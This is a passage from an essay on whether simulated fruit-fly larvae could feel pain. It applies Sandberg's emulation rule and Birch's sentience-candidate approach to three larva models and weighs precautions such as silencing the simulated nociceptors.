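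Sandberg uses "emulation" to mean software whose internal causal structure is essentially the same as the original brain's. He proposes that a programmer could give an emulation a virtual painkiller, without the side effects of a real drug, by changing its parameters as the drug would or by blocking the output of its pain systems altogether. He warns that this works only if people know which systems produce the suffering.

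Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) is more selective. Birch starts from a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, whether deliberately or through carelessness. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if there is evidence of a realistic possibility that it is sentient, and enough evidence to work out what might harm it and what precautions would help. People who might harm a candidate have to consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk. A system that falls short of candidacy can still be an "investigation priority", meaning that someone should look into it further. Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens decide what is proportionate, rather than experts alone, because the decision depends on values as well as evidence.

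The requirement of a realistic possibility matters more because software is so easy to copy. If a program had a one-in-a-million chance of being able to feel pain and someone ran a million identical copies, either all of them would have the ability or none would. The chance of any suffering would still be one in a million, but if one copy could suffer, they all could. Someone who multiplies the probability by the number of possible victims will find this as bad as one certain victim. On Birch's approach, the number of copies can make a realistic risk more serious, but it can't make a far-fetched possibility realistic.

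### Three simulated larvae

The first case is a simulation of the rolling circuit alone, from the class IV neurons through the Basins to Goro. Sandberg's rule compares a simulation with its original. Here the original is the same circuit cut out of a larva and kept alive, because the program leaves out nearly all the rest of the animal. Few people who think an isolated spinal cord feels nothing would expect that tissue to be in pain, so the rule requires very little here, though it sounds demanding. On Birch's approach the circuit isn't a candidate, because the only evidence for pain in it is an escape response of a kind that continues in people who report no pain. Researchers can therefore simulate burns to the circuit as often as they like.

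A simulation of the whole larva with fixed synapses is harder to judge. Its inability to learn that an odour predicts a burn would not be enough reason to dismiss it. Dennett's imagined patient, who takes a drug that erases every memory of an operation, might still be in agony during it. If the simulation matched the living animal in everything except its fixed synapses, then under Sandberg's rule researchers should treat it as they think a larva should be treated. A version built from synapse counts, with every neuron modelled the same way, would not meet his definition of an emulation, so the rule wouldn't apply.

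The result of Birch's test for this second model depends on the larva. There is still little evidence that larvae have lasting negative states or protect their wounds, so the living larva looks closer to an investigation priority than to a clear candidate. The case for a simulation that lacks some of the larva's abilities can't be stronger than the case for the larva, so the sensible response is to learn more about larvae.

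If a programmer adds learning and lasting states by hand, as a learning rule and an alarm variable, that should hardly change how anyone treats the program, because of the gaming problem. If learning and lasting states arose instead from measured wiring, chemistry and connection strengths, the program would be an emulation in Sandberg's sense. Anyone who took pain in larvae seriously and couldn't rule out functionalism would have to take pain in the emulation seriously too. If later experiments made the larva a sentience candidate, I think the emulation would become one as well. Searle and Seth would disagree, and they may be right, but the arguments for their view aren't strong enough to rule out a realistic possibility that the emulation is sentient.

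Any precautions would have to be consistent with how people treat living insects. British law on animal experiments protects vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not flies. It would be odd to require a permit to burn a simulated larva when a researcher needs none to burn a real one. Modest precautions would be more fitting, such as switching off the simulated nociceptors when nobody is studying them and not simulating burns for fun.

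### What silencing the nociceptors would cost

In many projects, researchers could silence the simulated nociceptors with almost no effort. A researcher studying how a fly turns towards a moving stripe does not need the nociceptors in its abdomen, and can hold them at rest with one line of code. The main risk is that nociceptors contribute some background activity even when nothing is hurting the animal, so silencing them could change the results. The researcher can check by running the simulation a few times with the nociceptors on and comparing the results.

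In research on nociception, silencing the nociceptors removes the thing under study. Without their input, for example, nobody could use the model Basin neuron to learn how signals from a sting and a vibration combine.

A researcher could instead apply the painkiller further along, by blocking the neurons that carry the signal up to the brain. The Basins can excite Goro without the brain, so the short route to rolling would still work. The simulated larva would probably roll less often, and the modeller would have to allow for that. In a study of learning, blocking the brain route would ruin the experiment, because the larva can't learn from an injury unless the signal reaches its dopamine neurons.

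The easiest precaution is often to use a smaller model. A modeller who wants to find out which drug would reverse the sensitization of a burned larva's nociceptors needs a good simulation of the nociceptor and the chemistry around it, and can leave out the brain. When a study needs a complete animal, researchers can save and share a recording of each noxious run so that others don't have to repeat it.

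Sandberg's warning still applies. Silencing the nociceptors would do nothing for the *Doom* fly, because the damage signal goes straight to its dopamine cells. Silencing them also might not prevent something like fear of a passing shadow, or pain like that in a missing limb. Virtual painkillers are only as reliable as the theory of pain behind them, and there is no theory of insect pain that most researchers accept.

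### Is the caution empty?

A sceptic could argue that rules for sparing simulated flies and worms pain protect nobody, because no existing simulation has the animal's chemistry, needs and connection strengths. If a synapse count and a threshold are enough to qualify a model for protection, it is hard to see why a spreadsheet would not qualify too. The rules could even do harm, by leading the public to believe that a fly in *Minecraft* suffers or by diverting concern from living animals.

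I think the objection is right about the current demos. In a game where "burn" only plays an animation, there aren't even any simulated nociceptors to silence. The objection is also right about the rolling circuit on its own, and neither Sandberg nor Birch, properly read, asks for much there. But it wrongly treats all partial models alike. A simulated larva that lacks only plasticity and a sensor connected to a muscle are both partial, but a good argument for ignoring the sensor doesn't justify ignoring the larva.

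Another practical reason to settle the matter before a fuller model exists is that developers can't recall a simulated animal once they have released it. The compressed connectome in the *Minecraft* mod is only about 23 megabytes and comes with the software. Anyone who has a simulated animal in that form can copy it, edit it and run it as often as they like. A list like *FlyJack*'s, with one more line for what any shock or burn is connected to, would take a few minutes to write. A developer who came close to simulating a complete larva could also release it with the nociceptors switched off, and researchers who needed them could turn them on.
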